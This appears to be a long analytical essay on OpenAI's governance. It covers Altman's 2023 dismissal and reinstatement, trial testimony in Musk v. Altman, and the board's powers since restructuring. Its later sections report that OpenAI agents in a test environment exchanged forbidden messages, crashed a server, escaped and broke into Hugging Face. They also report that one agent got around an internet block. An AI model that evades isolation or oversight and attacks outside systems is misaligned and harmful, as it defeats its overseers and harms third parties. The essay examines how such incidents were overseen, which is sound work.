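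The best argument Altman's defenders have against the old board is about procedure. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, and without "a full inquiry or an opportunity for Mr. Altman to address" their concerns. Altman was the person most likely to know of any innocent explanation for the incidents. If he had answered badly, the directors would have had a stronger case to present to the staff.

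The directors feared that Altman would defeat them if he were warned. They could have addressed this by suspending him, hiring a law firm and postponing the final decision until the firm reported. OpenAI did hire a law firm, but three weeks after the dismissal and under a new board. A suspension might have provoked the same revolt, but it would have been easier to defend to employees than an unexplained dismissal. *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) reports that some witnesses at the trial accused the directors of following bad legal advice, while outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

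These failures weaken the board's conclusion as evidence, because the directors reached it after hearing mainly from Altman's accusers. They do not make the accusations false, nor do they weaken documents or first-hand testimony about an incident.

Some trial testimony directly supported Altman. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note detailing them before the board updated its conflicts policy, according to The Straits Times' *Musk’s failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had always been honest in their direct dealings. Achiam's testimony covers only those dealings, and it is consistent with the accusation that Altman told different people different things, since some of those people would have no complaint.

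Taylor's evidence, like the assurance in The Economist, concerns how Altman treated the new board. Altman had just lost his job over an accusation of withholding information, and during the new board's first three months lawyers were examining his conduct, so he had every reason to be unusually open. His openness then is good evidence that he could work properly with a board, which is relevant to whether the company should keep him, but it is poor evidence of what he told a different set of directors in 2022.

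A separate controversy that May shows that a director's good opinion may reveal little. Altman confirmed that OpenAI's exit documents had allowed the company to take back departing employees' vested equity, although he said it had never done so. "I did not know this was happening and I should have," he wrote (Fortune, 2024). If so, he could not have told Taylor and Summers about the provision, however forthcoming he was. His explanation also helps his general defense, because a chief executive can leave his directors uninformed without deceiving them if he doesn't know the facts himself.

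### Altman's own account

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he had not tried to deceive the former directors, that there had been misunderstandings, and that they had dismissed him without much explanation. He told the court that he had been "very angry and hurt and upset", Courthouse News reported, and that a job at Microsoft would have been easier and very lucrative. He said he returned because he believed in OpenAI's mission.

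This account is plausible but very general. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer, Molo, put the directors' accusations to Altman, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman gave no direct answer when Molo asked whether he always told the truth. According to DW, when asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first called himself honest and trustworthy, then said, "I do not think so," when Molo repeated the question.

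Lawyers prepare witnesses to answer in this way. If Altman had flatly denied ever misleading anyone, Molo could have discredited him with one counterexample, and hardly anyone could truthfully make such a denial. Asking for the exact testimony is also sensible when a hostile lawyer is paraphrasing it. But Toner's main accusations had been public for two years, and the court had unsealed parts of the depositions four months earlier, so Altman had had ample time to prepare a detailed answer to each accusation. His testimony is consistent with innocence but adds little to his earlier denials.

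Altman also had more to lose than any other witness, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from a company valued at $852 billion, a figure from CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Who chose the new board

Taylor and Summers wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Altman similarly told OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, according to California Insider. This is formally correct, because only the sitting directors could fill the seats.

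However, the outgoing directors did not choose their successors freely. Courthouse News reported that their resignation was a condition of Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) wrote on the day he came back that he had "secured a more favorable board". Almost all of the staff had threatened to leave, so the directors were picking people Altman would accept. The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman had to submit to an investigation.

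Courthouse News's account of Molo's questioning raises a doubt about one of those concessions. It describes a place for Altman on the new board as part of the condition for his return. If both sides had already agreed in November 2023 that he would eventually get a seat, the investigation was less of an obstacle than it appeared. But he rejoined the board only in March 2024, after WilmerHale had finished, and a deal that made his seat depend on the outcome would have been proper. The terms themselves would show which deal the two sides made.

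Taylor and Summers would have found it hard to rule against Altman even if they were not his friends. They had joined the board as part of the settlement that restored him, and the committee then asked the board to "endorse the November 21 decision to rehire" him and Brockman. An adverse conclusion would have meant dismissing him a second time, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave over the first dismissal. A conscientious director in that position might well ask whether Altman's conduct required removal and be relieved to find that it didn't. Such a director could honestly reach that answer while believing that Altman had sometimes misled the former board.

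The unanimous vote also looks less impressive because only three directors seem to have cast it. OpenAI's announcement names only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as sitting members at the time, and presents three more as newly elected. On that reading, two of the three votes came from the chairs of the committee that made the recommendation.

D'Angelo's vote is the most informative of the three. He had voted to dismiss Altman and knew what the former directors knew, and a harsh finding would have partly vindicated him. His support suggests that by March 2024 he thought Altman should stay. But the committee had framed the question so that he could agree without withdrawing the charge he and the other directors had made, and he had seen what happened when they acted on it.

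Summers left the board in November 2025 after the release of his emails with the financier Jeffrey Epstein (Fortune, 2025), so he can no longer answer for the review as a director. Taylor testified at the trial, but the judge's order prevented him from presenting the review to the jury as an independent investigation, so Musk's lawyers had no occasion to cross-examine him there on WilmerHale's findings.

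## Why the dismissal was reversed in five days

The four directors gave way and agreed to take Altman back between Friday 17 November and Tuesday 21 November 2023 because other people controlled things OpenAI could not do without. The bylaws did not oblige them to reinstate him, no court overruled them, and no investor could outvote them. Text messages and testimony from Musk v. Altman now show much of the bargaining hour by hour.

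### A successor with one night's notice

Field reported that the directors signed the document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive on Thursday 16 November, the day before they announced the dismissal. They told Murati that night. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, calculated that she had less than 24 hours to prepare.

Microsoft had slightly more warning than the one minute reported in the press that week. At 11:44 on Friday morning, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, asking for an urgent call. She reached him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was being dismissed. Altman testified that on the video call he warned the directors that a blog post would throw the company into chaos (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s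 battle*).

Brockman, Pachocki (then the head of research) and a handful of other researchers resigned within hours. Scott wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would leave too.

If Altman's account is right, the directors were bargaining over his dismissal less than a day after announcing it. When Nadella texted him at 7:42 on Saturday morning, Altman replied that he was on a call with the board. He wrote on Sunday that the directors had asked him on Saturday morning to come back. Press reports at the time also described talks about his return.

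Microsoft spent Saturday preparing an alternative to OpenAI for Altman. That evening Nadella sent him a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and senior lawyer. Smith had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file when the state office in Washington opened on Monday, and he promised to "support Sam in whatever way is needed". From then on, Altman could negotiate knowing he had somewhere else to go. The directors' only alternative to him was an interim chief executive who was unsure that she wanted the job.

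### The texts of 19 November

Starting on the Sunday, two days after his dismissal, Altman exchanged 78 text messages with Murati over about 14 hours. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces the messages, which became trial exhibits. In the morning Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to an arrangement and wanted until the end of the day. Altman and Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor, had told him that was too slow.

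By seven that evening Murati was meeting the directors, and she told Altman that the signs were "Directionally very bad". The directors would not let him join, and they wanted a new chief executive other than Murati in place that night. She called their choice a "rando twitch guy", and Altman guessed that she meant Emmett Shear. When he asked whether the staff should send the board a letter, she said it wouldn't matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit and cared only about keeping his hand off AGI. Murati was paraphrasing the directors in hurried messages to a man she wanted reinstated, so this is weak evidence of their exact position.

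In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. He remembered Toner answering that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but for him the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

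Toner's reply has a logic to it, because a charity that exists to benefit humanity has no duty to keep a company alive in all circumstances, and it is hard to pressure a director by threatening a collapse she is ready to accept. But the board's readiness to let OpenAI collapse only worked as a threat if the research would stop too. Late that night Altman wrote to Murati that if they failed to win the company back, "we have a new thing and the compute and the ip". He presumably meant the Microsoft subsidiary, Microsoft's computers and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology. If the directors had let the company collapse, the same people would have carried on the same work outside the board's control.

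Murati was still the board's interim chief executive when she sent these messages. By 8:36 p.m. she had rehired Altman, and she told him that D'Angelo knew, though neither of them mentioned the terms. She had asked Nadella to join her meeting with the directors, then texted him, "I'm not putting my name on this". Field links that message to a statement in which the board stood by the dismissal as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. In the passages Field quotes, the board complains of Altman's "lack of transparency" but gives no example.

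The directors had given executive authority to Murati, who used it against them. Toner testified that Murati had been willing to serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and that Murati did not see how much her own support would have helped to legitimize it. Murati complained that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in the same trial coverage, and she had asked the directors for a fuller explanation. Yet she wrote in her texts that Sunday that they had "walked me through all the reasons", so by then she was refusing to back a case she had heard in some detail, and much of which she had supplied. The directors needed to find out before Thursday whether she would defend the decision in front of the staff.

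### Anthropic and the search for a chief executive

With Murati unwilling to continue and the whole executive team threatening to resign, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, which summarizes a press account, reports that Toner testified about a late-night call on a merger that would have made Dario Amodei the head of OpenAI. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes her calling it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

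Accounts differ on how far the idea of merging with Anthropic went and who raised it. Sutskever said in his deposition that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Marketing AI Institute reported that he said the talks ended over "practical obstacles" and identified Toner as the director who suggested the merger. Toner publicly disputed his account. In November 2023 the press reported only that Amodei had turned the board down. Reports that week also said that Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI had refused the job of chief executive.

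The talks with Anthropic made the directors look biased. On Sunday evening, Altman asked Murati whether the directors wanted OpenAI's technology to go to Anthropic, because "that's what team thinks". Toner had praised Anthropic in print a month before. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer also raised Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely about that association. None of this shows that Toner was acting for a competitor, and the simpler explanation is that the directors had run out of candidates. But they were asking several hundred suspicious employees to trust them, and approaching OpenAI's closest competitor could only make that harder.

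Microsoft could probably have blocked the merger. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019, described by GeekWire, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including mergers, distributions and changes of structure. Approval required a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. One of its executives testified that these rights still existed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The directors could therefore replace the chief executive without asking Microsoft, but would very likely have needed its consent to do so through a merger.

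### The letter

At 11:47 on Sunday night, Murati, the interim chief executive, told Altman that she had thought about his proposal and was "on board". He answered that it was the best chance to get the company back and keep its people together, and that the staff needed a petition in which everyone said they would quit and join. He had asked about sending a letter earlier that evening, so employees may have been preparing one already, but he and Murati were discussing how to use it.

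At 1:16 a.m. Murati texted Nadella to confirm a sentence for the petition, which said that Microsoft had assured every OpenAI employee of a job at the new subsidiary with the same compensation. She added that she was removing it from the public document and passing it on privately. Nadella confirmed it after seven. By about 4 a.m. nearly 500 people had signed, and Murati told Scott that the staff would release the letter soon if the board did not resign immediately. About 745 of 770 employees (roughly 97 percent) eventually signed, though some counts run above 750. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever signed before dawn.

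The signers objected to how the directors had dismissed Altman. They also accused the board of replacing Murati "against the best interests of the company", which is hard to reconcile with Toner's testimony that Murati had not wanted to continue in the role.

The letter signed by nearly all employees made their threat to leave credible, but it is weak evidence of what they thought of Altman. Employees who signed could expect either Altman's return or a job at Microsoft on the same pay, while those who refused risked being left in a company with no researchers. Once half the staff had signed, even an employee who was glad to see Altman go had good reason to sign too. Toner has also said that many feared retaliation if they did not support him. The resignations on Friday are better evidence of personal loyalty, because those employees left before Microsoft had offered them anything.

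### The settlement

On Tuesday morning Altman told Nadella and Scott that things looked "reasonably positive" for a board of five. Nadella asked whether it would still be Summers, one other person "and you three", which seems to include Altman. By the end of the day the plan was for a board of three, with Altman as chief executive but not a director. The directors may have made that change a condition of their consent, but the published messages contain no explanation for it.

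Altman sought Microsoft's approval for possible directors. GeekWire, using a version of the thread with the names restored, reported that Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a longtime Amazon director, because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. Altman also asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with" Summers, whom Smith thought too unpredictable.

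Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions, as it legally could. Microsoft also did not get everything it wanted. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Microsoft put forward 14 names and only one ever joined, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom OpenAI appointed the following year. Summers got his seat despite Smith's warning. But the objections to Greene and Gordon concerned Microsoft's competitors, not the charity's mission. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Microsoft's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough that OpenAI would not "blow up".

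Murati told Scott at 9:33 on Tuesday evening that there was an agreement. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the nonprofit board. D'Angelo, who had spent the weekend looking for a compromise, kept his.

### Money, computing, loyalty and fear

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were about to be able to sell shares to investors in a tender offer led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The price valued the company at about $86 billion, The Information reported that week, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Staff had accepted their stakes on terms that warned them the company might never make a profit, and the sale would let them turn those stakes into cash anyway. It went ahead after Altman returned. No signer is on record as having joined the revolt for the money, so the case that money was a motive rests on the size of the sums.

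Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Spread evenly over 770 people, that is more than $32 million each, although the actual split was certainly uneven. Microsoft's offer therefore removed the main financial reason for an employee to stay under Shear. Other investors had much less leverage. They had no votes on the nonprofit board, so they could only push for Altman's return, consider lawsuits and threaten to withhold money. The press reported that some of them did the first two.

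Microsoft also ran the computers on which OpenAI depended. In a complaint hosted by HackerNoon, Musk's lawyers alleged that Microsoft had so far paid only a fraction of the $13 billion it had promised, and that withholding its cloud service would have crippled OpenAI. They made the first claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. The published messages contain no threat by Microsoft to cut off money or computing. Such a threat would have been odd, because Microsoft was selling products built on OpenAI's models and assuring its customers that the service would continue.

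The complaint also quotes Nadella's boast about OpenAI that "we are below them, above them, around them". Zilis told the jury she found this "terrifying" because she took it to mean complete control. Nadella was trying to reassure people who depended on Microsoft, and he exaggerated what the company could do. Microsoft learned of the dismissal too late to object, and on Sunday it failed to talk the directors out of appointing Shear.

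Nadella explained the offer as a way to protect Microsoft from its competitors. GeekWire reported that he said in his deposition that the worst result would have been for OpenAI's staff to leave and join those competitors. At trial he said he had not wanted recruiters to pick off the employees, according to California Insider, and Courthouse News adds that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk. By his account, Microsoft would have made the offer whether or not Altman had been candid with the directors, and he testified that he never found out what they meant when they questioned Altman's candor.

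Personal loyalty does not explain why Murati did as much as anyone to bring Altman back. She had told him in writing in 2022 that his constant changes of priority caused "chaos and churn", and she stood by that criticism under oath. Commentators mentioned loyalty more than any other pressure during the week of the crisis, when employees answered Altman with hearts on X and repeated the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people".

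Fear that the company would fall apart better explains Murati's actions, and it is the best supported of the four pressures. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she was worried about it "completely blowing up", according to Bensinger and Babu (2026). Her messages from the time match this testimony. On Monday morning she begged Nadella for a public show of unity so that researchers would not go to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis, of Google's AI laboratory, and Musk. Nadella also said he had been very worried that the staff would leave "en masse", according to The American Bazaar. Sutskever gave the same fear as his reason for changing sides. The fear also reinforced itself, because each person who prepared to leave gave the next one more reason to do so.

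### Two explanations

One explanation for the reversal is that a board cannot remove a chief executive, even if the bylaws allow it, when it depends on staff and investors who support him and whom it does not control. If so, better reasons and a longer timetable would not have saved the decision, and even people who believed the accusations would have sided with Altman once the staff began to leave.

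The rival explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They gave Altman no warning and Murati one night's notice, and they gave the public no reasons. On this view, the staff rebelled against how the directors had acted, and enough of them would have stayed if the board had published its case and had a willing successor. This explanation also implies that the people who knew the accusations best should have been the board's firmest allies.

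Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the written case against Altman, yet both signed the letter demanding that the board resign. This supports the structural explanation, but less strongly than it first appears. Both said they acted to prevent a collapse, which was likely partly because some 700 other employees had heard no reasons for the dismissal. If the board had given those employees a dated list of incidents on Friday afternoon, Murati and Sutskever might never have had to choose between supporting the dismissal and preventing a collapse.

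The timing also favors the structural explanation. Brockman and Pachocki resigned on Friday, before anyone could tell whether the directors had a good case, and by Saturday night Microsoft had a company ready to receive the staff. Nadella would have had the same motive to hire them even if the directors had explained themselves well. The offer would have been pointless only if the directors had made an accusation so serious that researchers refused to follow Altman, and they never claimed to have one.

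But no structural explanation predicts what the directors did next. On Saturday, by Altman's account, they asked him to come back. On Sunday they decided against reinstating him and appointed the company's third chief executive in three days, and around the same time they discussed handing the company to a competitor. These actions gave employees reason to doubt the board's competence even if they had no opinion of Altman. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The signers also complained about the process, but this is weak evidence of incompetence, since people who dislike a decision for different reasons can usually agree that it was badly made.

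## The nonprofit's powers since 2023 and how they have been used

The directors who dismissed Altman complained that they could not find out what was happening inside OpenAI, and they could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI has changed its rules three times since then, the last time under pressure from two state attorneys general. The board's conduct under the new rules can show whether the weaknesses exposed by the crisis have been fixed, but not what the 2023 board could have done, because only Altman and D'Angelo remain from that board and the company is far larger.

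### Three rounds of changes

The first changes came in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that the WilmerHale review was complete. The company adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The board also created committees, including one on mission and strategy, and elected three directors from outside the company.

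In September 2024 the board made its Safety and Security Committee independent. The Decoder reported that its chairman was Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and that its other members were D'Angelo, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Its members are directors, whereas no director is known to have sat on the 2023 deployment safety board.

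In the third round, OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024 because under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. She and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised version. It turned the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of shares.

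OpenAI's promises to California Attorney General Bonta are in his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed. The nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but the text does not call that power "sole", so other shareholders may be able to remove directors too.

### What the directors can find out

In 2023, the directors could inspect OpenAI's records, but they had to know what to look for. The safety committee's chairman now has a right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must also receive all the information that board regularly gets, and anything else it gets about safety and security. The nonprofit can use the company's staff, research and models without paying, and if they disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides.

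These rights still depend on what managers tell the company's own directors. If managers withhold a fact from those directors, the chairman's rights give him no way to learn it. According to Hagey, the directors of 2023 learned of Microsoft's test in India only because an employee mentioned it to one of them. The hotline gives such an employee a formal way to report, but OpenAI did not specify in its announcement whether directors would read the reports.

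The nonprofit also needs staff to follow up on what it is told. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who opposed the restructuring, found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help its directors supervise the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly to give away money. Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the jury in Musk v. Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he was not disowning the nonprofit's duty to supervise. But nothing in his answer indicates that the directors have their own experts to check what managers tell them.

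The directors in 2023 probably had no more resources. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported that the nonprofit's annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI moved its work into the for-profit company.

The new rights faced a serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier warnings. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

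It is not publicly known whether any of these warnings reached Kolter's committee. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman asking when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of its recommendations (Blumenthal (2026)). If Kolter knew about the messages in May, the new channels worked, and the committee should explain why the testing continued. If he learned of them only after Hugging Face reported the attack, the directors were as poorly informed as Toner was about ChatGPT.

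### Who the directors are

Half of the nonprofit's directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI. Of the ten whom Not For Private Gain listed in early September 2026, only Altman did. But all of them except Kolter also sat on the board of the company that the nonprofit is supposed to control. The nonprofit's power to remove the company's directors is of little use if its own directors would have to remove themselves.

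Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by the group's count. Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July, lead the digital bank Nubank and the bank BNY, which both buy OpenAI's services. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* linked their appointment to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. These ties make it harder for a director to fall out with Altman, but they do not all favor a hasty release, because a customer who may want a model soon also wants it to be reliable. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. It excludes employees and managers but otherwise lets the board decide who qualifies.

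The safety committee is more independent than the full board. Of its four members when it became independent in September 2024, only D'Angelo appears on the group's list of directors with commercial ties.

OpenAI also has until late October 2026 to seat a second director who serves only on the nonprofit board. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, to that board and to the safety committee. Christiano sees a significant near-term risk that people will irreversibly lose control of AI, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage. He also said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Given these public views, he is unlikely to approve releases as a formality.

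If Christiano stays off the company's board, his appointment appears to meet Delaware's condition, which requires two directors who serve only the nonprofit. California's wording is narrower and requires "at least one current NFP director", besides the committee's chairman, to serve only on the nonprofit board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Bonta may accept a director appointed later, since the purpose is the same.

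### Stopping a release

In 2023 the board could order managers to hold back a product, but managers did not have to ask the board before releasing one. Now the safety committee can demand changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

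This power is weaker if the committee has only a veto, because the directors must then learn of a model's release in time and object. A right of approval would require managers to get the directors' agreement first. OpenAI promised Bonta a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, describes something closer to a veto. The chief executive or his delegate makes the final decision on each release, and an internal advisory group can only make recommendations. The safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

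OpenAI wrote the framework six months before the restructuring and has not updated it since. It has published neither the contract nor a definition of "safety and security". Kolter read the phrase broadly, telling the Associated Press that his committee's concerns covered the "entire swath" of such issues (Fortune (2025)). His successor could read it more narrowly.

The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's sworn testimony on 12 May 2026. According to the trial transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and he recalled no pushback from the company. Kolter made the requests himself, and his testimony describes directors changing what managers would otherwise have done. Nothing comparable is on record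 for the 2023 board, unless Toner's questions about the GPT-4 enhancements delayed two of them.

In the passages quoted, Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. A week's delay while staff finish a test is a much weaker check than a refusal that makes OpenAI miss a launch date. Managers may not have pushed back because they accept the committee's authority, or because it has never asked for anything they were reluctant to give. Kolter was also defending his own committee's record in a case against OpenAI. His testimony still shows that the committee does more than receive briefings.

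### Surviving a revolt

The 2023 board lost because staff and Microsoft could take OpenAI's work elsewhere. The new rules do not prevent this, and the conditions set by the two attorneys general do not bind employees or investors. If the nonprofit installed directors who dismissed Altman, researchers could again threaten to resign.

The attorneys general can, however, help protect the structure itself. The nonprofit must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own rights over the board. If the two sides disagree about the agreement, a San Francisco court decides. These rules make it harder for investors to use a crisis to force the nonprofit out. They would also have constrained the directors, who discussed a merger with Anthropic over a single weekend in November 2023. Under the present rules, the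 directors would almost certainly have had to wait three weeks before agreeing to one.

The Foundation held about 26 percent of OpenAI, worth $130 billion, when the restructuring closed, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake would have fallen to about 22.3 percent (26 × 730/852), worth about $190 billion.

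That stake does not make the board much stronger in a staff revolt, because the Foundation's wealth is mostly shares in OpenAI. If the staff walked out, the shares would lose value just when the directors needed to hold firm. A director deciding whether to stop an important release also knows that the delay could leave less money for medical research and the Foundation's other causes. On safety matters, directors must consider only the mission. This rule is meant to exclude shareholders' interests, but a director could sincerely believe that the Foundation's grants are part of the mission.

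The board is not known to have made any decision since 2023 that provoked staff or investors, so this weakness remains untested. A public share offering would add a large new group of investors who could punish an unpopular decision by selling.

### The pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI's most expensive acts of restraint came in August and September 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of its framework for cyberattacks. Such a model could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding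 back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. The company reported "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that new monitoring would increase the computing needed to run monitored models by about 20 percent.

OpenAI wrote "we" throughout that post and did not mention the board or any committee. When a monitor raises a serious alarm, OpenAI's safety, security and research teams decide whether to pause the activity. Altman also used "we" when he announced the decision, writing "We have paused some frontier RL training", according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

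OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development as its framework required (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But the framework is management's own policy, and the chief executive decides on changes to it, though the board can reverse him. It also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, not just slow it, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI confirmed Astra as Critical on 1 September, after restarting its largest run, without having added those safeguards to the framework. OpenAI could answer that its August posts specified them. The group also notes that the promise to halt is missing from a shorter policy, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law. Only breaches of the shorter policy expose OpenAI to penalties under that law.

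In late September, OpenAI announced a second pause in training its most capable models after an agent got around a block on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026)). According to Сизов's report, the safety committee has the final say on releases, so it may have rejected the model, but managers may equally have withdrawn it before the committee considered it.

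A voluntary pause by management shows that OpenAI's leaders were willing to accept the drawbacks of pausing on that occasion, but it isn't evidence of a check on them. They had several reasons to pause after the Hugging Face attack, including the risk of lawsuits, pressure from politicians and a planned share offering. The committee may still have influenced them, because managers often withdraw plans they expect to be refused, and that kind of influence leaves few traces. Minutes showing that the committee asked for a pause, or that managers had meant to continue until it objected, would be evidence of the board's influence in these episodes.

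### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

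OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it had fired of mishandling sensitive information, and later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, after the three had accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, OpenAI again defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

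In a joint letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about Astra to the news site The Information and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it.

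Neither side's account can be checked from outside. Korbak and Wang have given specific explanations, but both have reputations to defend. OpenAI has been vague, although employers often avoid publishing details about people they have dismissed. The two gave different reasons for their dismissals, which could mean that OpenAI found separate violations or that it looked for grounds to remove staff it considered troublesome. Blumenthal's letter three weeks earlier had cited a public post by Korbak for the claim that Astra was harder to monitor. That made Korbak a visible source for one of OpenAI's critics, but it does not show why the company dismissed him.

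The reported statements don't mention the nonprofit board having any part in the dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him. The dismissals still matter to the board, because part-time directors depend on employees like these to learn what managers have left out. If the three did break the rules on confidential information, OpenAI could dismiss them without weakening oversight. But if it dismissed Korbak for being too open with an auditor, other employees will be more careful about what they tell METR, the hotline or Kolter. The safety committee was supposed to be overseeing the investigation that two of the three had worked on, so it had good reason to ask for the evidence before they left. It is not known whether it did.
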